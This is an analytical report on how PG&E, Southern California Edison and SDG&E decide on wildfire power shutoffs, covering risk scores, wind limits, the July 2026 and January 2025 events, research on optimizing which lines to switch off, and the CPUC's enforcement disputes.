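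The late October 2019 shutoffs were about 11 times as large, measured in customer-hours, and cost about $1.2 billion at the lower estimate of outage costs. A fire on the scale of Kincade would have cost about $1.3 billion, so the shutoffs were worth it if the damage PG&E found would have led to even one such fire. At the higher estimate, the shutoffs cost about $5.8 billion, more than the $2.6 billion cost of two such fires. Whether they were worth it therefore depends on the cost assigned to an outage, which is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

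Fast-trip settings make later shutoffs harder to justify. Since 2022, PG&E has been able to leave a high-risk line on with the settings active instead of switching it off. If the settings prevent 82 percent of ignitions in a windstorm, the added benefit of a shutoff is limited to preventing the other 18 percent. In the example, to justify a shutoff, the chance of a $1.3 billion fire without either measure would have to be about 50 percent instead of 9, and the chance of a $15 billion fire about 4 percent instead of 0.8. The settings may work less well in an extreme storm than on an average high-risk day, which would strengthen the case for cutting the power.

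## How utilities decide to cut power in 2026

Before each shutoff, California's utilities check whether the weather is dangerous enough, score the lines exposed to it, and compare the likely harm of a fire with that of an outage. They do not calculate a break-even chance. The fullest account of these steps is PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026), which the company filed after its shutoff of July 15, 2026.

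### Minimum conditions

PG&E first looks for places in its high-risk areas where the forecast meets all of these conditions:

- sustained wind above 19 mph
- relative humidity below 30 percent
- moisture below 9 percent in dead twigs and below 12 percent in small dead branches
- a score below 0.36 on a satellite measure of how green the vegetation is
- a chance above 20 percent that a fire, once started, would become catastrophic

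In 2018, the company's criteria started at sustained winds of about 25 mph and humidity of about 20 percent. Milder weather can meet the current criteria, but meeting them only starts the review.

The wind limit is also flexible. PG&E's meteorologists may consider places where the forecast is 2 mph below the limit if everything else qualifies, because weather models tend to underestimate strong winds. Abatzoglou and colleagues found that a margin of that size made a large difference under PG&E's earlier criteria. The effect is probably smaller now that a place must pass an additional test.

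PG&E lists three such tests, based on the circuit's catastrophic fire score, how a fire would behave, and known defects. Any one of them can bring a circuit into the shutoff. The company also requires its criteria to hold in more than 140 of the small cells on its map, an area of about 38 square miles.

### The catastrophic fire score

The score combines the chance that a line starts a fire with the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic:

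score = 1,000 × chance of ignition × chance that the fire becomes catastrophic

PG&E builds the first of these chances from two machine learning models:

chance of ignition = chance of an outage × chance that the outage starts a fire

The outage model was trained on about 650,000 outages since 2008. It uses wind, the height of nearby trees, the age of the poles, slope, soil moisture and the local history of failures. The second model was trained on outages since 2015. It estimates how often an outage starts a fire, given the weather and whether fast-trip settings are on. Splitting the problem this way makes sense because outages are far more common than ignitions, so there is much more data on them.

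Both models give more weight to recent years. If PG&E insulates a circuit's wires and outages become rarer, the circuit's score should gradually fall and PG&E should shut it off less often.

Suppose in one cell the chance of an outage is 4 percent, the chance that an outage starts a fire is 25 percent, and the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic is 50 percent. The score is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5. PG&E's threshold is 6, so the line would stay on unless it met another test.

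A known defect can change that result. When inspectors find a dangerous tree or a worn part, they tag it, and PG&E divides the score by a number that depends on how urgent the repair is. That number must be below 1, since the company says tags raise the score. If it were 0.8, the score of 5 would become 6.25 and the line would qualify for a shutoff. The adjustment is sensible given the line's condition that day, but it also means customers can lose power because PG&E has not yet made a repair.

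The score is probably better for ranking places than for estimating the true probability of a catastrophic fire. If each of 140 cells had a 6 in 1,000 chance of starting one in a given hour, PG&E's lines would start nearly one an hour, which is a higher rate than in even California's worst windstorms.

PG&E chose the threshold by testing 68 versions of its criteria on past weather. It wanted criteria that would have triggered shutoffs for as many as possible of the fires its equipment had started in high winds, while keeping the number of shutoffs down. Its report gives the threshold as 6 in two charts and 7 in part of the text, perhaps left over from an earlier version.

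PG&E says that the model could have prevented fires including the Camp Fire, which destroyed Paradise. That is doubtful, because this score covers distribution lines and a transmission line started the Camp Fire. It is also easy to choose a threshold that catches past fires. A better test would use fires that PG&E did not use to choose the threshold.

### When a line is unlikely to fail

PG&E may shut off a line with a low score if a fire there would be very hard to stop. To judge this, it uses Technosylva's simulations of a fire's first eight hours and looks for fires that spread faster than about 2,000 feet an hour, with flames more than 10 feet long.

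The company's reason is that its outage model cannot easily predict some causes of fire, such as an animal on the equipment, a car hitting a pole or debris blowing in. New poles and well-trimmed trees do little to prevent these accidents.

The test follows the same logic as the break-even calculation, in which a tiny chance of losing a town can justify an outage. But the simulation cannot show how small that chance is. If PG&E relied on this test alone, customers on a rebuilt line could lose power as often as those on a neglected one.

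### Transmission lines

PG&E applies the same minimum conditions to transmission lines but scores them separately. For every tower or pole, it estimates the chance of failure from the forecast wind, the winds the structure has survived, past outages and inspection results. It combines this with the chance that a fire would become catastrophic. A second score covers trees, using aerial laser surveys that show which ones are tall enough to hit the wires and have a clear path to fall. PG&E can also include a transmission line in the shutoff because of fire behavior or known defects.

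The company then takes its list of lines to the state's main grid operator. The two study where power would flow without those lines and whether other utilities or towns would lose their supply. This can take several hours, so the list of affected customers may still change shortly before the shutoff.

This method is more detailed than the one PG&E used before the Kincade Fire, but it still depends on inspectors finding worn parts.

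### Comparing the fire with the outage

Once PG&E has a list of circuits, it uses a risk-benefit tool to compare the harm from a fire on each circuit with the harm from cutting its power. The Commission required this kind of comparison after finding that PG&E had not made one in 2019.

| Type of harm | From a fire | From a shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | The most people a simulated fire could reach, multiplied by a fatality rate | An estimated rate per million customer-minutes without power |
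| Loss of service | Not counted | Customer-minutes without power |
| Money | Buildings the fire could reach, multiplied by a cost for each | The cost of running the shutoff, plus a set amount per customer |

PG&E gives extra weight to customers at greater risk, such as Medical Baseline households. It converts the harms to a common scale and divides the harm from a potential fire by the harm from a shutoff. A result above 1 favors cutting the power.

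PG&E's list of inputs to the tool does not include the chance that a fire will start. If the tool leaves it out, it compares a certain outage with a fire that probably won't happen. If the simulated fire had a 1 in 50 chance of happening, the ratio would have to exceed about 50, not 1, for the shutoff to do more good than harm. PG&E estimates the chance of ignition earlier in the process, but a line that qualifies through the fire-behavior test may have a very low chance of starting a fire.

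The estimate of deaths from shutoffs is also rough. PG&E derives it from its own shutoffs of 2019 to 2021 and from other large outages, including the Northeast blackout of 2003 and the outages caused by Hurricane Sandy. These events differed greatly in length, weather and how much warning people had. An average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a particular hospital or household.

The tool can also underestimate the harm from a fire because it counts only the first eight hours. The Kincade Fire, for example, did much of its damage days after it started. The meteorologist in charge may therefore recommend a shutoff even where the tool estimates that the outage would do more harm than the fire. PG&E describes no equivalent rule for leaving the power on when the tool favors a shutoff.

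About 12 hours before the planned shutoff, staff switch from forecasts to weather stations, cameras and observers. The meteorologist briefs the company's officer in charge, who makes the final decision and is not required to cut the power, whatever the score.

### The shutoff of July 15, 2026

California's dangerous winds usually blow from the land toward the sea. In July 2026 the wind came off the ocean from the northwest. Wind from that direction is normally cool and damp, but high pressure inland had weakened the damp layer near the coast, so this wind was dry. PG&E's forecasters had been more worried about lightning until July 13.

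| Time | What PG&E did |
|---|---|
| July 13, 6:30 p.m. | Put its emergency staff on standby |
| July 14, 6:00 a.m. | Opened its emergency center |
| July 15, 12:30 p.m. | Decided to cut the power |
| July 15, 12:42 p.m. | Switched off the first circuit, in Monterey County |
| July 15, 6:07 p.m. | Switched off the last circuit, in Marin County |
| July 16, 6:47 a.m. | Gave the first weather all-clear |
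| July 16, 8:38 a.m. | Gave the last weather all-clear |
| July 16, 4:17 p.m. | Restored the last circuit |

PG&E missed the target of warning public safety partners at least 48 hours before the shutoff. The warnings were due by 12:42 p.m. on July 13, about six hours before the company put its staff on standby. It phoned county emergency offices that evening, but 89 local agencies and 180 critical facilities did not get the early notice. PG&E does not count these missed notices as failures, because the rules call for early notice only when possible.

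That defense is reasonable here, because a utility can't warn people about a storm it has not yet forecast. Southern California Edison (2026) also did not identify dangerous winds for July 15 until July 13, at the southern end of the same stretch of coast.

PG&E warned 7,790 customers and cut off 5,186 in eight counties. About a third of the warnings were false alarms, and a procedural error delayed cancellation notices to more than 60 customers. Sixteen customers lost power without warning because PG&E had no working contact details for them.

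PG&E limited the shutoff by switching off only parts of 13 circuits, which kept the power on for about 22,000 customers, and by supplying nearly 800 more from other lines. Without these measures, it would have cut off more than five times as many people.

Federal forecasters only partly agreed about the danger. The agencies that plan for large fires rated the risk high in Marin, the inland East Bay and parts of the central coast. The National Weather Service issued a red flag warning for the mountains of Santa Barbara County, where PG&E cut power to one customer. Its offices in Monterey and Hanford mentioned elevated danger but chose not to issue warnings, which PG&E does not need in order to cut power.

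The risk-benefit tool favored a shutoff on all 24 distribution circuits under consideration, including eight that PG&E left on. It also favored shutting off one of the two transmission lines. The second line served no customers and had no fire data, but it had to be shut off too because it was connected to the first.

PG&E also had to explain why it could not rely on other measures. It said that extra tree work and turning off automatic reclosers would not reduce the risk enough. It did not mention fast-trip settings, the most obvious alternative. The ignition model accounts for those settings, but the Commission asks utilities to evaluate each alternative, and PG&E's two sentences about trees and reclosers barely evaluate any.

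### How long people were without power

PG&E reports that it restored power in 3.6 hours on average. It appears to have counted from the all-clear, not from when the power went off. The times listed for each circuit imply that outages lasted 15.5 to 27.6 hours, with an average of roughly 20 hours per customer. Some customers got their power back before the rest of their circuit, so the true average is probably a little lower.

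The difference matters most to the 151 Medical Baseline customers who lost power. The outage would have outlasted most medical backup batteries, so a household that saw the 3.6-hour figure could badly misjudge how much backup power it needs. PG&E says it contacted all 288 Medical Baseline customers in the area it had considered for the shutoff, but it counts a notice left on the door as successful contact.

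A local official also told PG&E that the outage had affected the emergency department at Sutter Delta, a hospital whose backup generator was not working. The company sent a technician. An average rate of harm per customer-minute can't show this kind of danger.

### What finding no damage shows

Before restoring power, crews, some in helicopters, checked about 619 miles of line. They found no wind damage and no branches or other hazards on the wires, although gusts had reached 55 mph at two weather stations.

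The result makes it unlikely that the shutoff prevented a fire from a fallen wire or a branch caught on a line. But wires may have swung together, or a branch may have brushed a line and fallen, without leaving a trace.

PG&E may have been right to cut the power even if crews found nothing serious afterward. At Warner and colleagues' average values, the outage and the work of managing it cost about $2.5 million. A 1 in 500 chance of a fire as costly as Kincade would justify that cost. If fast-trip settings would otherwise have prevented most ignitions, the chance would need to be about 1 in 90. At odds that low, crews would usually find nothing serious after a justified shutoff.

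PG&E's patrols found no damage or hazards in July 2026. At the rate of its 2021 shutoffs, they would have found about 29 cases. At the much lower rate of late October 2019, they would have found only two or three, and finding none would not be surprising. The July wind may have been less destructive than the storms of 2021. But if patrols keep finding nothing after winds from the ocean, PG&E's models are probably overestimating the danger from those winds.

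PG&E concluded that its thresholds were still adequate. It supported this conclusion mainly with its tests on past fires and gave little attention to what its crews had found in July. A more useful review would compare the predicted and actual numbers of failures after every shutoff.

### Edison's wind limits

Southern California Edison, which revised its limits after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, uses a method that is easier to check. Its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) explains that a line must generally meet both a fire danger limit and a wind limit before the utility cuts power.

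Edison's fire potential index runs from 1 to 17 and combines wind, dry air and the moisture in living and dead vegetation. The usual limit is 13, but it is 12 near the coast and 11 on Catalina Island, which has few firefighters and is hard to leave. Edison can also lower the limit where a fire would be especially dangerous.

The wind limit depends on the type of line. Edison can switch off segments of some circuits separately, and each segment can have its own limit.

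| Type of line | Starting limit, sustained wind | Starting limit, gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution, bare wire | 31 mph | 46 mph |
| Distribution, entirely covered wire | 40 mph | 58 mph |
| Subtransmission, between distribution and transmission | 56 mph | 68 mph |
| Transmission | 68 mph or more | 82 mph or more |

The limits for bare wire match the level at which the National Weather Service issues a wind advisory, when branches and debris may start to fly. Where such winds are rare, Edison may use a lower limit based on the strongest 1 percent of past winds on the circuit. Covered wire has a higher limit, so customers can benefit directly from hardening.

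Edison may then lower these limits if a patrol in the previous week found a problem, if a fire would threaten many people, or if firefighters are already busy. These reductions can bring the limit for a transmission line down to 51 mph of sustained wind.

Edison bases most of its decisions on live wind readings. Staff cut power when the wind reaches the limit, or sometimes shortly before if it is still rising. They act earlier on lines that could start a fire capable of spreading from house to house through a city, and on lines whose equipment is awaiting review or repair and might not survive strong wind. If the forecast exceeds 40 mph for a distribution line in either group, Edison may shut it off when sustained wind reaches 25 mph or gusts reach 35 mph. It shuts off transmission lines in these groups near the start of the dangerous period.

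Waiting for the wind to arrive before cutting power avoids many outages but produces false alarms. In late July 2026, Edison warned 5,631 customers and cut off only 65, or about 1 percent. Earlier that month, PG&E cut off about two thirds of the customers it had warned. Two events are too few to compare the companies' overall accuracy, but they show what each approach can mean for a customer deciding whether to book a hotel after a warning.

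Edison also has a tool for comparing harms. It assumes that a shutoff lasts 24 hours and costs each customer $250, more than four times Warner and colleagues' estimate for an ordinary household. It gives half the weight to safety and a quarter each to money and lost service. Like PG&E's tool, it rated the fire as worse than the shutoff on every circuit Edison was considering in late July, including the 11 that stayed on. Because almost every circuit passes this test, it does little to determine which ones are shut off.

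### SDG&E's alert speeds

SDG&E sets a wind "alert speed" for each circuit. According to SDG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026), its meteorologists plan restoration for when they expect gusts to fall 7 mph below that speed and keep falling. This margin reduces the chance that crews restore a line just before the wind picks up again, but customers stay without power a little longer.

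SDG&E also has a fire potential index, which combines wind and humidity with the condition of grass, dead wood and living plants (SDG&E, 2024). By 2024 the company had 222 weather stations, the densest network of any utility in the country. With local readings, it can confine a shutoff to the windy part of a circuit. It did so on 11 circuits during a January 2025 shutoff, which kept the power on for more than 10,000 customers.

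SDG&E's *Cortes de energía de seguridad pública*, written for the public, lists the factors the utility considers, including wind, temperature, humidity, plant moisture, reports from its crews and advice from fire agencies, but gives no thresholds or weights. In 2008 SDG&E asked the Commission to approve five exact triggers, which a customer could have checked against a weather report more easily than the current list.

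The three methods involve a trade-off between precision and openness. PG&E's models can account for the trees beside one stretch of line, but an outsider can't easily reproduce the score. Anyone with a weather station can check whether a gust exceeded Edison's 46 mph limit, although the company can adjust that limit.

### Choosing lines by optimization

*Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald, 2020) proposes considering all the lines together when deciding which to switch off, and calls this the optimal power shutoff problem. Switching off one line may affect nobody if a second line stays on, but may black out a town if the second is also off. A utility that judges each line separately can miss this.

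One version of the problem limits the total fire risk and looks for the smallest loss of supply. Huang, Dilkina and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk*, use this version. In simplified form, it is:

minimize: total unserved demand + 0.01 × number of lines switched off

subject to: sum of (z × R) over all risky lines ≤ the risk limit

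Here R is the fire risk of a line, and z is 1 if the line stays on and 0 if it goes off. The small penalty discourages switching off lines for no benefit. The solution must also obey the limits of the network:

- A line that is off carries no power, and a line that is on carries no more than its capacity.
- No generator produces more than it can.
- At every point, the power coming in equals the power going out, and unserved demand there cannot exceed the demand.
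- Power divides among the live lines according to a simplified version of the laws of physics.

In a simplified example, a power station supplies two towns, Ashby, which needs 60 megawatts, and Benton, which needs 40. Line 1 runs from the station to Ashby, has a risk score of 6 and can carry 100 megawatts. Line 2 runs from the station to Benton, has a risk score of 5 and can carry 50 megawatts. Line 3 joins the towns, has a risk score of 4 and can carry 50 megawatts. The total risk of the lines left on may not exceed 9.

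| Lines left on | Total risk | Unserved demand | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | 0 MW | No |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | 0 MW | No |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 0 MW | No |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 50 MW | Yes |
| 1 only | 6 | 40 MW | Yes |
| 2 only | 5 | 60 MW | Yes |
| 3 only | 4 | 100 MW | Yes |
| None | 0 | 100 MW | Yes |

A simple rule that switches off every line with a risk above 5 would cut line 1. All the power would then have to flow through line 2, leaving the towns 50 megawatts short. The best solution keeps line 1 on, although it is the riskiest of the three, and switches off the other two. This leaves a smaller shortage than the rule does, 40 megawatts, and lowers the total risk from 9 to 6.

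In this example, raising the risk limit from 9 to 10 would allow lines 1 and 3 to stay on, and nobody would lose power. The mathematics can't determine whether that extra point of risk is acceptable.

Researchers can also reduce wildfire risk and lost supply together, with a weight on each, as Piansky, Taylor and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023) instead minimizes risk while still serving a chosen share of demand, such as 90 percent, because without that requirement the safest solution is to switch off the entire grid. This approach suits a regulator who wants to know how much risk the state could avoid by giving up 5 percent of its supply.

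### Would it work on a real grid?

With three lines, there are eight combinations to check. Each extra line doubles the number, so checking a network the size of California's can take a computer more than a day, and by then the forecast has changed.

Huang and colleagues trained a machine learning model on solved examples to predict which lines should stay on. They accept the most confident predictions and use an ordinary solver for the rest. They tested the method on an artificial network that follows the routes of California's real transmission lines, using fire danger maps from 2020 and 2021.

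On 54 difficult days, the solver alone did only slightly better in 30 minutes than a rule applied to each line separately. Guiding the solver with the predictions reduced its average score for lost supply and switched-off lines by about half, from 29.6 to 15.1, under the same risk limit. Running the solver for 24 hours without the predictions gave a slightly better result than that.

The test suggests that utilities could protect people from fire with much smaller outages, but it covers only transmission lines, and most shutoffs involve distribution lines. It also considers one hour at a time and bases each line's risk on the land it crosses, without information about the line's age or condition. Piansky and colleagues found that different ways of converting a map of fire danger into a risk for each line can lead to different shutoffs.

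The objective also counts every megawatt equally. In the example, Benton loses all its power because it is the smaller town, and it would lose it even if its hospital had no generator. Researchers could give some customers more weight, but someone would have to choose the weights, as PG&E and Edison already do in their tools.

*Co-optimization of power line shutoff and restoration under high wildfire ignition risk* (Rhodes and Roald, 2022) describes a method for planning shutoffs and inspections together and revising the plan as new forecasts arrive. This could help on a line such as PG&E's slowest to be restored in July 2026, where customers waited nine and a half hours after the all-clear. A plan that allowed for inspection time might keep a line on if it would take all day to patrol, and switch off one that crews could check in an hour.

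A line's fire risk may also depend on how much power it carries, since a heavily loaded wire gets hotter. Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, argue that the risk can jump once the load passes a certain level. They trained a program by trial and error on two simulated local networks, with 54 and 138 connection points. Methods that assumed risk rises steadily made unnecessary cuts at low loads and, in an extreme fire scenario, left dangerous loads on some lines. How much the program would help on a real network depends on whether the jump exists there, and the jump may matter less when the main danger is a branch hitting the wire.

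Liability may be a greater obstacle than computing time. The best solution can require a utility to keep its most dangerous line on because switching off others does more good overall. If that line started a fire that destroyed a town, the company could owe billions of dollars under inverse condemnation, even if it could show that the plan had reduced the total risk. Shutting off every line above a risk threshold may black out more people, but it is much easier to defend after a fire.

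## January 2025 to late 2026: the Los Angeles fires and wider shutoffs

In January 2025, while fires burned through Los Angeles County, Southern California Edison carried out the largest shutoff in its history. That shutoff and a second one the same month cut off 515,589 customers and 10,174 critical facilities, according to the CPUC's *SCE’s Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (2025), a letter from the Commission's president to the company. Edison had cut off about 183,000 customers in October and November 2019. At 2.5 people per customer, the January total is about 1.3 million people, though some probably lost power in both shutoffs and are counted twice.

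The longer of the two events lasted 15 days, but every outage within it may have been shorter. Edison counts the whole period in which its shutoff procedures are active as one event, even if it includes several windstorms. The utilities commission's president, Alice Reynolds, told the company to report distinct events separately. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a family lost power once for two weeks or three times for a day.

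The Center for Accessible Technology, the disability group, said Edison had missed a record number of required warnings, and cited reports that the outages had kept people from receiving news of the fires and evacuation orders. Phones had also failed during the Sonoma County evacuation in 2019. The Center's account appears in the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Center for Accessible Technology* (2026), a proposed ruling on whether the group should be paid for its work.

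### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started on the evening of January 7, 2025, in a canyon in the foothills above Altadena. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings.

Edison said it had already switched off its distribution lines just west of the canyon. It kept four transmission lines across the canyon switched on because, it said, the wind had not reached the higher limit it used for transmission lines. Another transmission line beside them had carried no power since 1971.

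Edison has suggested that the idle line may have started the fire. Current in a live wire can produce a voltage in an idle wire beside it, an effect called induction. Shortly before the fire, a fault elsewhere on Edison's network briefly raised the current in the live lines, which may have induced enough voltage in the idle line to make it arc.

Residents who sued Edison said it should have switched off the live lines and either removed the idle one or grounded it properly. The federal government filed its own suit in September 2025, accusing the company of negligence. That autumn Edison began offering payments to victims who agreed not to sue. By the end of 2025, investigators had not announced a cause and no court had decided who was responsible. In a filing that December, the Center for Accessible Technology described the January fires only as "plausibly linked" to Edison's facilities.

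If induction caused the fire, switching off the four live lines would probably have prevented it. But Edison, like PG&E before the Kincade Fire, had reason to treat transmission lines differently, because shutting them off can black out distant towns.

### From too many shutoffs to too few

For years, most people who complained about shutoffs said that utilities cut power too readily. The Altadena plaintiffs said instead that Edison had not cut enough. Both complaints can be right, because Edison may have blacked out too many customers on distribution lines while leaving on the few transmission lines that mattered most.

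The Center made both criticisms, telling the Commission that the January shutoffs had "increased the chaos on the ground" without stopping Edison's equipment from starting fires. The second criticism goes too far, because switching off some lines could have prevented fires even if a line that stayed on started one. Such a fire would show that Edison had chosen badly which lines to switch off.

The city of Los Angeles gets its electricity from a city-owned utility, the Department of Water and Power. In January 2025 the department had no program for cutting power ahead of a windstorm. It relied on other precautions, such as turning off automatic reclosing in dangerous weather.

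The Palisades Fire, which started the same day as the Eaton Fire and burned a large part of the city's west side, drew attention to that policy. But federal prosecutors say it grew from a fire that a man set on January 1. If so, a shutoff would not have prevented it. The argument for the city to adopt shutoffs is therefore that its lines could start fires in a future storm.

### Why Edison's numbers rose

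Edison's shutoffs had increased before the fires. Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) lists 12 shutoff events in 2020, 8 in 2023 and 20 in 2024. All the other utilities that the Commission regulates had 14 combined in 2024.

| Year | Edison's shutoff events | Customers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 34,000 |
| 2024 | 20 | About 137,000 |
| 2025 | 14 | Nearly 526,000 by August 1 |

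Edison counts an event even if it prepares for a shutoff but never cuts the power, so its event count is a poor guide to the number of blackouts. In 2025 the company had fewer events than the year before, but they affected far more people. Almost all of that increase came in January. From February through July, Edison cut off only about 10,000 more customers.

Edison attributes the increase to extreme weather, better weather models and, more recently, lower thresholds for cutting power. LAist reported that Edison also redrew its map of high-risk areas, adding 130,000 customers. Two wet years had left more vegetation to burn. Some communities had their first shutoffs in 2025, and their residents complained.

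Edison revised its fire potential index in 2025, mainly because of what it had learned from the January fires. It had adopted the index from SDG&E in 2018, then recalibrated the scale and raised the limits across much of its territory in 2021. The 2025 revision made shutoffs more likely. Edison changed how it reduces the wind limit on riskier lines and allowed itself to lower the fire danger limit when it expects many circuits to meet the shutoff criteria at once. Large wind-driven fires had tended to start on such days.

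The other change concerned which reading counts. Edison had recalculated the index every ten minutes and used the latest figure, which could swing up and down. It now uses:

index = the higher of the live reading and the highest forecast over 24 hours

Suppose the limit is 13, the forecast peaks at 13.5 in the afternoon, and the live reading is 12 when the wind picks up that night. The line would qualify for a shutoff under the new rule but not the old one. Because the new figure can never be lower than the live reading, the change can only add hours in which a line qualifies.

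These changes cannot explain the jump to 20 events in 2024 or the huge January shutoffs, because Edison made them afterward. They matter more for the smaller shutoffs later in 2025. Local officials told the Commission that they had not known about or understood the new limits. A town that had kept its power through several windstorms could now lose it in equally strong wind, and its clinics and water agency might have no backup power because they had never needed it.

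### The president's letter

Reynolds wrote to Edison's chief executive on October 3, 2025. She credited the company with improvements since 2018, including covered wire and free batteries for medical customers, but said its performance over the previous 18 months had raised serious concerns. These concerned the size and length of the shutoffs, the new limits and how Edison had introduced them, and the company's warnings.

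Customers, county officials and state officials had all complained, and some said Edison had cut their power without the required notice. Reynolds wrote that missed warnings were "not a mere customer service issue", because emergency agencies need the warnings to coordinate their work. She ordered Edison's leaders to meet every two weeks with the Commission and the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, the state body that reviews utilities' wildfire plans. At those meetings Edison had to show how it would make "measurable improvements".

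Southern California Edison replied ten days later in *October 3, 2025 Letter Regarding SCE’s Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (2025), acknowledging that its handling of shutoffs had "not always met expectations". The meetings began on October 28. Edison published the resulting plan on May 28, 2026, nearly eight months after the October 3 letter.

### Edison's six actions

| Action | Main commitment | How Edison will judge it |
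|---|---|---|
| Harden the circuits it shuts off most | Finish 4 circuits in 2026 and 13 more by the end of 2028 | Fewer, smaller and shorter shutoffs on those circuits |
| Improve forecasts | Extend detailed forecasts from four days to seven by November 2, 2026 | Quarterly reports on accuracy |
| Test sensors and drones | Install about 500 more sensors and five docked drones by the end of 2026 | Length of outages where crews use them |
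| Inform communities | Brief 95 percent of city, county and tribal governments in risk areas by June 30, 2026 | Attendance at meetings and handling of complaints |
| Automate warnings | Reduce manual approvals by June 30, 2026 | Share of required warnings missed |
| Correct contact details | Check phone numbers and emails, and review Medical Baseline customers monthly | Share of missed warnings caused by bad contact data |

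The first action should help most. Edison reviewed 22 circuits that shutoffs affected more than once in 2025, not counting January. It generally raises a segment's wind limit only after hardening the whole segment. One remaining mile of bare wire can therefore keep everyone on a segment at the lower limit, so finishing a nearly complete segment may spare more people than starting a new one.

Edison estimated how much less time the wind would have spent above each circuit's limit from November 2023 to November 2025 if the work had already been complete. Some of the results were:

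| Circuit | Events in 2025, excluding January | Most customers affected | Work complete | Less time above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birchim | 6 | 579 | June 2026 (planned) | About 70% |
| Doble | 5 | 2 | December 2028 (planned) | About 80% |
| Scout | 5 | 3 | Already underground | About 80% |
| Tungsten | 3 | 1,645 | August 2027 (planned) | About 90% |
| Bonanza | 3 | 1,269 | October 2025 | 100% |

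Burying a line is sometimes not enough. Scout is entirely underground, but it gets its power through Doble, which has 13 miles of line that Edison has not yet hardened. Scout's three customers must wait for the work on Doble.

In 2025 Edison reduced the number of Tungsten customers likely to lose power from 1,645 to 65 by adding a switch and a weather station, without rebuilding anything. The hardening there will take until August 2027.

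These improvements would do little in a storm like the one in January 2025. Edison left that month out because it considered the windstorms anomalous. The largest numbers of customers affected on each of the 22 circuits add up to about 7,400, or just over 1 percent of the January total. The plan focuses on people who lose power repeatedly, which is a fair priority, but Reynolds had also written about the January shutoffs. Edison's wider hardening program is more likely to reduce a shutoff as large as January's.

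### Faster inspections

The sensors and drones could shorten the wait for power after the wind drops. Edison installed 990 sensors, called Gridscopes, on poles along parts of five circuits. Each runs on solar power, has a camera, and can detect a fallen wire, a leaning pole, a branch on the line or wires slapping together. Two days after Edison installed one of the sensors, it reported a broken support wire. By the end of January 2026, the sensors had sent 15 alerts.

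If the sensors prove reliable, crews may be able to restore some lines without visiting them. The sensors could also detect wires touching during a storm, which a patrol can miss. That would help show whether a shutoff had prevented a fire, though somebody would still have to judge whether the contact would have caused one.

Drones used to be slower than driving in hilly country because the pilot had to keep the aircraft in sight. Edison now has federal permission to fly them out of sight, and newer cameras work at night. Darkness is the most common reason that Edison's customers wait more than eight hours for power after the wind drops, so night flights could spare some of them a night without electricity. The company was training about 30 field workers for this in 2026. It expected to check the early results on the ground, so power might not return any faster in the first season.

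Edison's shareholders are paying for both trials under a settlement over the fires of 2017 and 2018. The company says the rest of the plan needs no new money from customers.

### Warnings and missing targets

Edison sends an advance warning when it estimates at least a 25 percent chance that a customer's line will meet the shutoff criteria, so it accepts many false alarms. It says a higher threshold would leave more people without warning.

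The sixth action, on contact details, addresses a small part of the problem, since Edison estimates that bad contact information accounts for only about 1 percent of missed warnings. In a trial, Edison emailed about 90,000 customers to confirm their details, and about 8,000 responded. The work is still worthwhile for households with a ventilator, where one wrong number can be dangerous. Cal Fire found that some warnings had gone to school district offices instead of the schools that were about to lose power.

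Most missed warnings have other causes, such as wind stronger than forecast or delays inside the company, so better forecasts and fewer manual approvals should help more. Edison also split its catch-all category for failed warnings into four, including sudden weather and system failure, which should make it harder to blame the wind for a staff mistake.

The plan's main weakness is that Edison promises fewer, smaller and shorter shutoffs without setting a target for any of these reductions. Edison will adjust its comparisons for weather by estimating what would have happened in past storms under new conditions. Some adjustment is necessary because a calm year would make any plan look successful. But without a target, Edison could report a tiny improvement as a success. Its first annual review is due by March 31, 2027.

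Attendance is also a poor measure of whether people understand the new limits. Edison's online meetings in 2025 drew more than 700 people, compared with about 120 at its in-person meetings, so moving online will probably raise attendance. The Commission would learn more by surveying residents on whether they knew about the lower limits.

### The dispute over enforcement

The Center for Accessible Technology had been asking since August 2024 for a stronger measure, an order to show cause. This would have required Edison to explain formally why it should not be sanctioned for failing to warn customers. The Commission refused the request three times.

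| Request | Grounds | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024: an order to show cause | Missed warnings in the 2023 season | December 2024 |
| January 2025: a rehearing | The refusal was legally wrong | April 2025 |
| July 2025: a change to the December decision | Worse performance in 2024 and January 2025 | October 2025 |

When the Commission refused the first request, it also closed the shutoff proceeding it had opened in 2018. The Center filed its second request on January 8, 2025, the day after the Eaton Fire started, while Edison's largest shutoff was still under way. The Acton Town Council supported the second request and said Edison had cut the town's power when there was no fire weather. The Utility Reform Network, Kern County and the city of Moorpark backed the third request.

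In its *Decision Denying Petition for Modification of Decision 24-12-005* (2025), the CPUC considered its safety staff's regular reviews sufficient to deal with the Center's concerns and said it could still order a hearing or take other action at any time. It also described changing a past decision as an extraordinary step to use sparingly.

The staff reviews lead to penalties, but slowly. In November 2024 the Commission approved a $2,339,690 penalty for Edison's 2021 shutoffs, and in July 2025 it approved an $826,260 fine for violations in 2022 and 2023. The Center argued that the second fine was too small and that Edison had not improved, but the Commission left the amount unchanged. The Commission had created a program in 2023 that lets staff cite utilities quickly, yet the fine for the 2023 season still took a year and a half, and Edison carried out its record January shutoffs before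 it was approved.

Reynolds drafted the third refusal, including the finding that staff reviews were enough, and sent it to the parties on September 25, 2025. Eight days later she wrote to Edison demanding meetings with its leaders. The two documents are hard to reconcile, because the president would not have needed to intervene if the ordinary reviews had been sufficient.

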